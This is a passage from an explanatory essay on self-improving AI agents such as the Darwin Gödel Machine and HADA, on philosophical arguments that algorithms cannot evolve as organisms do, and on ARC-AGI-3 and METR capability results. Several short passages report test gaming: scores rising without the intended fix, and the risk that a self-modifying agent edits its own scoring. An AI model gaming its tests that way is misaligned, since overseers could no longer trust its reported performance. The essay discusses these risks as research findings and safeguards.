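| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always copies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

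Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because every new agent had to build on the latest one, even after a bad change. Copying only the best agent worked much better, but not as well as the full system. The full system's best agent on SWE-bench came from a lineage whose score dropped twice, so a search that always copied the best agent would have missed it.

The third row is the most relevant to self-improvement. The archive still grew, but the original agent wrote every new version, so better agents couldn't pass on greater skill at making changes. The score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system. On these figures, a little over a third of the full system's gain on SWE-bench depended on agents modifying themselves.

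There is also some evidence that the agents got better at producing successors. In the full system, 41 of 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 when the first agent made all the changes. But self-modification without an archive also produced only 26, so self-modification needed an archive of good parents to choose from.

These differences are large but not very certain. A run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The ten-point difference between the first and third rows on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50.

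### Other models, benchmarks and languages

An evolved agent might be useful only with the language model and tasks it evolved with. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the model or the benchmark and comparing the first agent with the best evolved one.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Language model in the test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
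| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

"Darwin Gödel Machine" concludes that the improvements carry over between language models. The results on SWE-bench support this strongly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent did no better than it had with the older model, while the evolved agent did much better, so the first agent's crude tools had evidently been limiting the newer model. The results on Polyglot hardly support the conclusion, since both gains are just over one percentage point. The agent that evolved on Polyglot seems to have adapted mainly to o3-mini, the language model it used when it was tested.

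Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent that evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

So an evolved set of tools can be useful outside the conditions in which it evolved, which was rarely true of the simulated creatures. But the ability to understand a bug report, plan a fix and write it came from the language model. The first agent solved a fifth of the SWE-bench tasks before any evolution.

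### What the scores leave out

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked its tasks, and they describe all of them as solvable, but that no longer looks right. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that models often failed. It reported that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

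This weakens the 50.0% as a measure of skill more than it weakens the comparison between agents. The first and last agents used the same language model and faced the same tests, so both could draw on whatever the model had memorised, and faulty tests would probably lower both scores. But better tools could have helped the model use solutions it remembered, in which case part of the rise would not reflect better problem-solving. Zhang and colleagues suspected that SWE-bench was in the training data, and they added Polyglot partly because it is less well known.

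A score can also rise for the wrong reason when the test is new. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to look for ways to stop language models from hallucinating, but scores rose without the intended fix. Sims's block creatures similarly exploited errors in simulated physics. The consequences could be worse with self-modifying agents, because an agent that does well on the test writes the next generation. Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in isolated environments with time limits, and reported no sign of harmful behaviour.

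### Editing the method of improvement

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several relatives of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, because an agent that performs poorly may have descendants that perform well. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. This sounds more like learning than evolution, the survey's term for it, because a single agent is adjusting to its task. That makes it closer to adaptive integration.

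Other systems can also change how they improve. One was Gödel Agent, and another was Hyperagents, which some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers released in March 2026. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example, HADA. It designs optimisers, programs that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function by trying different inputs. The first optimiser was a simple evolutionary algorithm with a small neural network that adjusted two of its settings, so HADA used evolution to improve an evolutionary algorithm.

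HADA has two agents, both running on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The hyper agent first reads the results of earlier rounds and rewrites the task agent's instructions, and it may also rewrite its own. The task agent then edits the optimiser. The computer trains and tests the new optimiser and stores it in a family tree. HADA picks parents in much the same way as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

An optimiser's score is the fraction of the distance it covers from its starting value to the best possible one, so 1 is perfect. After 100 rounds, HADA's best optimiser averaged 0.967 on test functions it had not trained on. The first optimiser scored 0.883, and the best that people had designed scored 0.894. Yu and colleagues report a gain of 121.7% over the human-designed optimiser, but they measure both scores from 0.834, the worst competitor's score. HADA removed about 70% of the human-designed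 optimiser's remaining error, which is still a very good result.

It is much less clear whether self-editing caused the improvement. The largest late gain came in round 63, after the hyper agent had changed its own instructions to look for really new designs. This suggests that self-editing helped, but Yu and colleagues never ran HADA with it switched off. They did switch off changes to the optimiser's neural network, which lowered the score to 0.904, and tried other language models, which gave scores between 0.952 and 0.962.

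The instructions also give reason for doubt. Yu and colleagues describe the optimiser as evolving "from zero", but before the run began, people had written in the hyper agent's first prompt that the task agent had made only small adjustments in previous experiments, and that scores had therefore stopped rising for more than 20 generations. They had also listed better algorithms by name. By the end, the hyper agent had added two main items to its own prompt, a firmer demand for a change of algorithm and an instruction to check that the task agent had obeyed.

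The task agent's prompt changed far more, growing from a few words to several pages that included a nearly complete program for one of the recommended algorithms. The hyper agent couldn't edit the files that ran the loop and scored the results. This was a sensible precaution, because otherwise it could have raised its score by changing the test.

### ASI-Evolve and human guidance

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built ASI-Evolve to search, with human guidance, for better AI designs, training data and learning methods. The system draws on a store of human knowledge in each round, and a separate component turns experimental results into lessons for later rounds. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* quotes one of the researchers, Xu Weixian, as saying, "We don't pursue 'blind evolution' without human guidance". He explained that the initial purpose and core ideas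 always come from people.

On one benchmark, ASI-Evolve's best design for an attention mechanism gained 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human design. These numbers measure gains in score, not speed, so New Atlas is wrong to describe the result as ASI-Evolve improving itself nearly three times faster. A better attention mechanism also doesn't improve ASI-Evolve itself unless someone trains a new language model with it and uses that model to run the search.

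### Does self-improvement accelerate?

A system that improves itself could improve faster over time if each improvement made the next one easier to find, or more slowly if the easy improvements came first. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, Wen and colleagues (2026) find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. But the studies so far "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

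These experiments are consistent with that. In Yu and colleagues' history of HADA, the score jumped from 0.877 to 0.920 in round 4 and didn't jump that much again until round 63. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents became more likely to produce working children, which is necessary for acceleration but doesn't demonstrate it. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving, and they expect the unchanging language model to limit how much it could improve.

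Letting agents rewrite the program that trains the language model may be a way past that limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest this but did not attempt it because of the cost. The inherited code could then affect the model's abilities as well as its tools, and evolution would select among methods of gradient training. But testing each child could require a whole training run, so even 80 rounds would cost far more than in the original experiment.

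Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports on a September 2026 preprint that sorts self-improving systems into five levels. At the lower levels, people still do most of the development. Such a scale can describe who does what, but it can't show whether progress speeds up. To find that out, researchers would need to have early and late agents improve the same starting program, using the same language model and the same amount of computing, and then test the resulting programs on tasks that weren't used to select either agent.

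## The argument that algorithms cannot evolve as organisms do

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine improve only at tests that people wrote. Some theorists think neither better tests nor more computing power would be enough, because a computer program is not the kind of thing that can evolve as organisms do.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make the case in roughly four steps:

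1. Organisms build and maintain themselves, so things can be good or bad for them, and they have goals of their own.
2. In pursuing these goals, they find new uses for things, and nobody can list the uses in advance.
3. An algorithm works within a space of possibilities that someone fixed beforehand.
4. So algorithms can't find truly new uses, and they can't evolve in truly new directions.

One of their examples is a screwdriver, which can also open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Another is an engine block, which can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a rack for wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody can say how many uses such an object has, though the number may not be infinite. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. For example, knowing that an engine block can hold down paper doesn't let you deduce that it can crack coconuts.

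A program could infer that the block can crack coconuts if it were told that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But Roli and colleagues wouldn't count this as a discovery, because the answer was already implicit in the facts the programmer supplied.

### Does a goal have to be your own?

A cell makes the enzymes that run its chemistry, and those enzymes help to make more enzymes. The cell's parts produce and maintain one another, an arrangement that biologists call organisational closure. A candle flame also keeps itself going by using up fuel, but it lacks this closure because it doesn't make the wick it depends on.

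In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that an organism has to work to go on existing, while anyone can store a program, erase it and load it again without harming it. He concludes that nothing matters to the program because it has nothing at stake.

Algorithms and organisms do differ in this way. Tierra's creatures, for example, copy their own code, but Ray's system provides the processors that run it. In a cell, the genes code for much of the machinery that reads them, so the machinery can evolve too.

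It's less clear that adaptive integration needs goals of this kind. Roli and colleagues describe someone who fixes a leaking ceiling with a cork, a wax-soaked rag and some duct tape. A tenant whose landlord ordered the repair would need just as much ingenuity, even though the goal came from somebody else. Roli and colleagues could reply that she can improvise only because she is alive and has other goals. But bacteria maintain themselves too, and they accept that bacterial improvisation is probably much more limited. Self-maintenance is therefore not enough for much improvisation, and nobody has shown that it's necessary.

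They also argue that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, so its actions never come from its own history. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that language models have plenty of history in their weights and in the text they have just processed. This answers the point about memory but doesn't address self-maintenance. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, call the memory and tool use of recent AI agents "engineered approximations of closure", because these agents don't produce the conditions that keep them running. This is true, but it doesn't establish what the agents will be unable to do.

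### Finding a use without a list

Roli and colleagues are surely right that nobody could write a complete list of uses for a screwdriver. But a program can find things that aren't on any list. For example, a program can search for prime numbers without containing a list of them.

A simple program could list every use that anyone can describe by printing every possible piece of text in order of length. Given enough time, it would print "crack a coconut on an engine block", along with a vast amount of nonsense. Finding out which suggestions work is the hard part, and it requires something to test them against.

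Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block to help. The robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that hardness matters and position doesn't. If the solution took several steps, the robot might see no sign of progress until the last one. They conclude that success would be "blind luck".

That describes a difficult search well, but evolution has no foresight either. In Lenski's flasks, the bacteria's ability to eat citrate depended on earlier changes that nobody could have recognised as progress towards it. Evolution couldn't have made any discoveries if blind luck can't produce them. If luck can produce them when selection preserves the useful accidents, then the robot's problem is too little time and too few intermediate steps.

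Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that organisms must decide what is relevant in a way that no algorithm can fully capture. They reason that an algorithm needs a defined set of options to search before it can solve a problem. Defining those options requires deciding what is relevant, but that is another problem with its own options to define, and so on forever.

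Organisms would face this regress too unless something stopped it, and Jaeger's own example suggests that inheritance does. A bacterium can tell nutrients from toxins because it inherited mechanisms that evolved to do so. Its ancestors didn't have to define the problem first, since those that responded badly left fewer descendants. A program can also inherit a starting point, from selection or from training, and even a poor one ends the regress.

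### Fixed rules and new things

Avida's 26 instructions can form about 6 × 10^70 different programs of 50 instructions, and programs can in principle be any length, so a fixed set of instructions allows an unlimited number of programs. Roli and colleagues accept this. They compare a program's world to LEGO bricks, which allow endless combinations but only of parts with known properties. They say that with sticky tape and a cutter, we could join the bricks in ways that no list of rules covers.

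DNA also combines a few standard parts, but Jaeger points out that while genes specify the order of the amino acids in a protein, the protein's final shape also depends on physics and on conditions inside the cell. A protein can therefore have side effects that no gene specifies, and evolution can use them. An instruction in Avida does only what its definition specifies. This is a good reason to expect less from Avida than from chemistry, but a simulation could have parts with more side effects.

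One objection is that physics is also a fixed set of rules, yet it produced organisms such as crows. Jaeger answers that this confuses nature with computation. Alan Turing's theory described people doing calculations by rote, and a process doesn't become a computation just because we can simulate it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues add that physical processes, unlike programs, don't obviously happen in separate steps.

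They may be right about all of this, but the reply requires only that fixed rules can produce new things, not that the universe is a computer. Jaeger therefore has to show that physics allows a kind of novelty that computation doesn't. He claims that organisms obey the laws of physics, but that these laws don't fully determine how organisms build themselves. This is much more controversial than the claims about engine blocks, and he supports it with theory rather than an experiment.

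Jaeger also concedes that programs can imitate systems that produce themselves, which mathematicians have known since John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing automata. But he thinks such imitations must be incomplete, relying on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Roli and colleagues compare Rosen's result to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. But they also say that relevant examples in arithmetic are "exceedingly rare in practice", and that we can always extend a model of an organism to include a behaviour it missed. If the comparison holds, a machine might lack only some very rare behaviours, and no animal shows every possible behaviour either.

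### Machines that meet the real world

The argument is strongest for closed simulations. Roli and colleagues point out that Avida's organisms can exploit a new food source only because someone defined it as food. The XLand agent that used a slab as a ramp is harder for the argument to explain, because nobody had listed "ramp" among the uses of a slab. If Roli and colleagues replied that this use was implicit in the simulated physics, then using an engine block to crack coconuts would likewise be implicit in real physics, and there would be no difference between discovery and deduction.

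Robots and other physical machines aren't limited to simulated physics. One counterexample is the "evolved radio", an experiment cited in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018), in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to search for electronic circuits that oscillate. Some of the successful circuits produced no oscillation of their own. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers, using parts of the circuit board as an aerial. Nobody had listed this use of the board, but an ordinary algorithm found it because it was testing real circuits.

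Jaeger objects that people have to provide a robot's sensors and motors, while an organism grows its own. This limits what the robot can detect, but a camera records the sharp corner of an engine block even if nobody has programmed the robot to look for corners. Similarly, an AI agent with open internet access can read about objects that didn't exist when its developers finished training it.

Language models are the most familiar challenge to the argument, which appeared in January 2022, before most people had used a language model. Roli and colleagues had already replied to a similar objection about deep learning, saying that a network finds patterns only among variables that people chose, and only for a goal that people set. But a language model's variables are pieces of text, and text can express any use that a person can describe.

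It's hard to show that a model has found a new use instead of remembering one. Asking about engine blocks is no longer a good test, because the coconut example is now on the internet. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres is better evidence, since it beat the best published result. But the problem and the test were precisely defined, and Jaeger's main claim is about problems that aren't precisely defined. Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), a podcast from July, presents the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a basic difference between organisms and AI. AlphaEvolve's result doesn't count against that, because people chose the problem.

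### Bodies and societies

Jaeger also thinks intelligence depends on having a body and living among others. Brains evolved to control bodies in a complicated world, and he says common sense applies only in the life of a "living social organism". Roli and colleagues add that common sense changes from one society to another, so nobody can write it down once and for all.

The way brains evolved doesn't determine what a mind needs now. Language models have learned a good deal of common sense from human writing without having bodies. This counts against the strongest claim about bodies, but it supports a weaker claim about society, because people produced the writing. Digital organisms that evolve without human writing would need another source of common sense, perhaps a society of their own.

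### Impossible, or only missing?

The argument has a strong conclusion, that evolution in a computer can never do what evolution did in nature, and a weak one, that present simulations leave out something important. These writers don't always distinguish the two. In his abstract, Jaeger calls general AI "extremely unlikely" in the current framework, but in the text he says that a language model will never set its own goals. Roli and colleagues call general AI impossible for algorithms but leave room for robots built from living cells. Rubin and colleagues are more cautious, accepting that computers can simulate living things in specific respects and denying only that an algorithm can completely describe how organisms produce themselves.

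In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) responds to a similar argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. He says they show only that general AI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. Roli and colleagues haven't shown logical impossibility either. They argue that because nobody can list the uses, no algorithm can find them, but that doesn't follow.

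The weak conclusion is much better supported. Digital organisms usually don't build the machinery that runs them, their parts have few side effects, and their worlds contain few things to discover. Roli and colleagues think limits like these explain why Tierra and Avida levelled off, though there are other possible explanations.

Rubin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marco Faggian with numerical evidence that closure can drive continuing diversification. The study concerns networks of chemicals that help to produce each other, which have a simpler kind of closure than organisms do. Its evidence supports the idea that closure matters, but if a calculation can reproduce the effect, that also suggests engineers could add some of what algorithms lack.

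### Lessons from developmental biology

Zeki Doruk Erden and Boi Faltings, of the Swiss university EPFL, also think that AI has taken too little from biology, but they expect better algorithms to fix this. Their paper *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) compares machine learning with the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that joined natural selection to genetics. In their account, the theory describes evolution as gradual change in a population's genes and largely leaves out how genes build a body. Gradient training similarly makes small changes to a huge number of weights, with little attention to how the network is organised.

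They blame this for the way neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. Suppose a network has a single weight, w. Its error on task A is (w − 2)², and its error on task B is (w − 6)². Training on both tasks together settles on w = 4, where each error is 4. Further training on B alone moves w to 6. The error on B falls to zero, but the error on A rises to 16, because nothing in the training preserves what the network learned about A.

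Developing organisms have more structure. They reuse parts, and some genes switch others on and off. Simple signals connect the parts, which biologists call weak linkage, so one part can change without the rest having to change. Variation and selection can also happen inside one body, for example when a growing brain forms many connections and keeps only some of them.

Erden and Faltings present two learning systems based on these principles and claim theoretical guarantees that the systems overcome several limits of current methods. Even if they work as claimed, they are evidence about how a single system can learn, not about whether a population will keep evolving. Sims's block creatures already had reusable genes for their bodies, but that didn't make their evolution open-ended.

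### A proposal for cognitive ecologies

Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes replacing gradient training with a system called RECLAIM, in which small self-maintaining programs would mutate at random and compete for a limited supply of computational energy. Programs that processed data efficiently would survive, and the rest would dissolve. Zare predicts that specialised brain-like regions, reasoning by analogy and motivation would appear without anyone rewarding them.

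These are predictions from what Zare calls a theoretical framework, so they aren't evidence that it works. The case for the framework also relies on the overstated claim that Tierra and Avida confirm that evolution has "the same creative force" in computers as in biology, when neither system came close to that.

Zare also argues that programs couldn't cheat, because there would be no human goal to misinterpret. But someone still has to write the energy rule, and Zare admits that it is "a designed selection criterion". A program that found an error in the energy accounting would thrive, as Sims's cheating creatures did. RECLAIM also wouldn't satisfy Jaeger, who doesn't think that a program simulating self-maintenance actually maintains itself.

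### What would count against each side

Critics can always say that a program's discovery was implicit in its rules, so both sides would have to agree on a test in advance. Suppose engineers evolved the software for a robot, and outsiders who had never seen the software then chose a room, some objects and a problem. If the robot often improvised solutions that took several steps, and its descendants built on them in directions that nobody had rewarded, the results would largely refute Roli and colleagues' claim that algorithms can't find new uses.

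Conversely, digital evolution might keep levelling off even with far more computing, realistic physics and richer environments, while artificial cells that make their own parts keep evolving new abilities in equally simple surroundings. That would count against the view that self-maintenance is irrelevant. Jaeger similarly predicts that if anyone ever creates general AI, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

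## What AI models have achieved without evolution

So far, the machines that cope best with unfamiliar problems are language models. Developers make them without evolution, using gradient training first on text and then on tasks that earn rewards.

No population of models varied or reproduced. The loss and the rewards took the place of selection during training. People wrote both and gave the model a large part of the internet to learn from. Whether one of these models can use several capacities together in situations nobody prepared it for needs a longer answer.

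### Skill and the speed of learning

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, instead of by how well it performs a particular task. Suppose two people can both find a town's station without a map, but one has lived there for ten years and the other arrived on Monday. They have the same skill, but the newcomer will probably learn their way around the next town faster.

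With enough practice data, a developer can train a system to do almost anything well, including play Go, without making it any faster at learning something else. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, therefore defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does.

That comes close to adaptive integration, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this way of measuring intelligence doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals. It also warns that a test built on the idea may end up measuring skill at one type of puzzle.

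### Games without instructions

In the foundation's first two tests, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turned one grid into the other. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as gravity, symmetry and objects that block each other. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

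The instructions to a language model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model still has to explore, work out the rules, discover what counts as winning and plan how to win.

If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap if it does much better than people. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so an AI that finished the first three levels with twice the human number of actions and then got stuck would score 25% × 6/15, or 10%.

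In March, the best of the first models scored 0.50%, which is too low for slow play alone to explain. The software ends an attempt at a level after five times the typical human number of actions, so even with squaring, an AI that finished every level just in time would score about 4%.

The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this human standard means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

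### Six months of scores

All of these scores come from the standard test software and from games that the foundation keeps private.

| Model | Developer | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | by July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Opus 4.6 scored only 0.25% at the launch, behind a Google model at 0.37%. The foundation later compared the models with a more typical player instead of the second best of ten, which probably explains the higher figure. Progress was slow at first. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, both before GPT-5.6 Sol.

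A better-prepared model can get the same score as one that learns faster. In an example from the older tests, the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC material.

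Preparation may have helped with the games too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the foundation credits Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and could have trained it on similar games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. One private test is limited evidence, but it suggests that some of the gain was skill at this kind of game.

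### Where the adaptation happens

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored much higher, 99.9%, on the same private games when it could use OpenAI's own system for managing context (the material a model has available as it works).

The two set-ups differ in what the model keeps between moves. The standard software keeps only the notes the model writes in its replies and discards its private reasoning after each move. OpenAI's system preserves the reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort.

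| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better without extra reasoning in OpenAI's harness (the software around a model) than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. But the headline goes too far, because OpenAI's harness adds memory, not knowledge of the games, and a person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July, in a similar dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, Chollet ruled out software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any user can turn on.

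In the standard column, Astra unexpectedly scored half as much with low effort as with none. One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible replies, which the software keeps.

Astra's weights were the same in both set-ups and didn't change as it played. Whatever it learned about a game was in its working memory, as with AdA in XLand. Gradient training had produced its ability to learn, and the surrounding software determined how much of what it learned carried over to the next move.

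Astra learned from very little experience. With OpenAI's system and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the action count includes only moves in the game, not thinking. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, and estimates that the energy a player's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

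### What a model keeps

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one public game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software. When GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning, it finished all six levels. The Decoder gives its overall score as 38.3%, against 7.8% officially. (That is nearly five times as high, while OpenAI claims only a tripling, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.)

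These experiments show that a model can keep what it learns during a game. They don't test whether playing nine other games would make it better at the tenth, which is closer to what people mean by learning from experience. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's early researchers, called the lack of such continual learning a major gap. He said you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember.

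Karpathy compares a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and its context to working memory. Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, gives rough storage figures for both in Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, while each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than knowledge, but they help explain why a model answers questions about a chapter much better when the chapter is in its context.

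Written notes offer a way around this. In a separate test, Astra could run its own code, and it built a small set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. A later copy of Astra could reuse these files, much as Voyager reuses its library of Minecraft programs. The copy would be like a person with severe amnesia who relies on excellent notebooks. Such notes can help a lot, but they leave out knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as much of what a good driver knows.

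A direct test would have one copy of a model play fifty new games in a row and keep its notes, while fifty fresh copies each played one of the same games. If the experienced copy needed fewer moves than the fresh copies in the later games, the model would be learning after deployment, even with fixed weights.

### Sixteen hours or three

ARC games are designed to take a person 20 minutes at most. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studies longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not by how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and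 cybersecurity, and METR also calculates a horizon for an 80% success rate.

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It couldn't give an exact figure because its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. The 80% horizon was just over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

Both numbers come from one curve, which METR fits to a model's successes and failures. A simple version of it is

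odds of success = (H/t)^k

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off. With H at 16 hours, odds of 4 to 1 at three hours require k to be about 0.83. The same curve then gives the lengths at which Mythos would be more reliable:

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

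The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more short tasks to measure one. We also can't tell from the table whether people are more reliable, because METR mostly bases a task's length on how long it took the people who completed it and leaves out those who failed.

Only some of the failures are due to chance. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts at a task that the model always fails won't help unless it can learn from the failures.

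Horizons also vary a lot between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) reported that they were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Models have improved since then, and OpenAI claims that Astra is the best in the world at using a computer.

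Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at data from inside OpenAI in November 2026. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could do with 80% success had grown much more slowly since June than the METR trend predicts. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

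### Does scale make evolution unnecessary?

People who think machines can do without evolution can point to the speed of progress. In six months, AI scores on unfamiliar games rose from almost nothing to 62.7%, or 99.9% with better memory. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to keep needing far more moves than people. Astra also does well outside games. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, on an index combining many tests, Astra leads in mathematics with 170 and is three points behind the leader in software engineering with 164. All of this took a tiny fraction of the computing that the evolution anchor would require. If more training keeps bringing such gains, engineers have little reason to use evolution.

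Sceptics reply that these are strange gaps for a general intelligence to have. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. The games are also tidier than life, because their rules and goals never change and every action has a predictable effect. ARC Prize acknowledges this and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports similar doubts from independent researchers.

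Astra had to discover what winning meant in each game, but its instructions told it to win. A goal supplied by someone else doesn't prevent ingenuity, as the tenant with the leaking ceiling shows, but it does leave people to decide what a model becomes good at. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in the spring that models reason well only where their training covers the subject and a computer can check the answers. If so, people must collect the knowledge and build the checks for each new field. Astra's success doesn't refute this, because a computer can check whether a player has won a game.

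On the evidence so far, much adaptive integration doesn't require evolution. Astra perceives, remembers, learns, works out a goal and acts on it in games it has never seen. More training has reduced the unevenness, and may reduce it further. There is less reason to expect more training to fix what happens after training stops, since even good weights then stay fixed. But this doesn't make evolution the remedy, because the miners on the beach also had fixed weights and had no memory at all.

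### Human writing as a shortcut

Karpathy thinks training on text already does part of what evolution does for animals. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in most of that ability. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they give a model a starting point by having it imitate what people have written. Karpathy calls this first stage of training "crappy evolution" and says it produces something more like a ghost than an animal.

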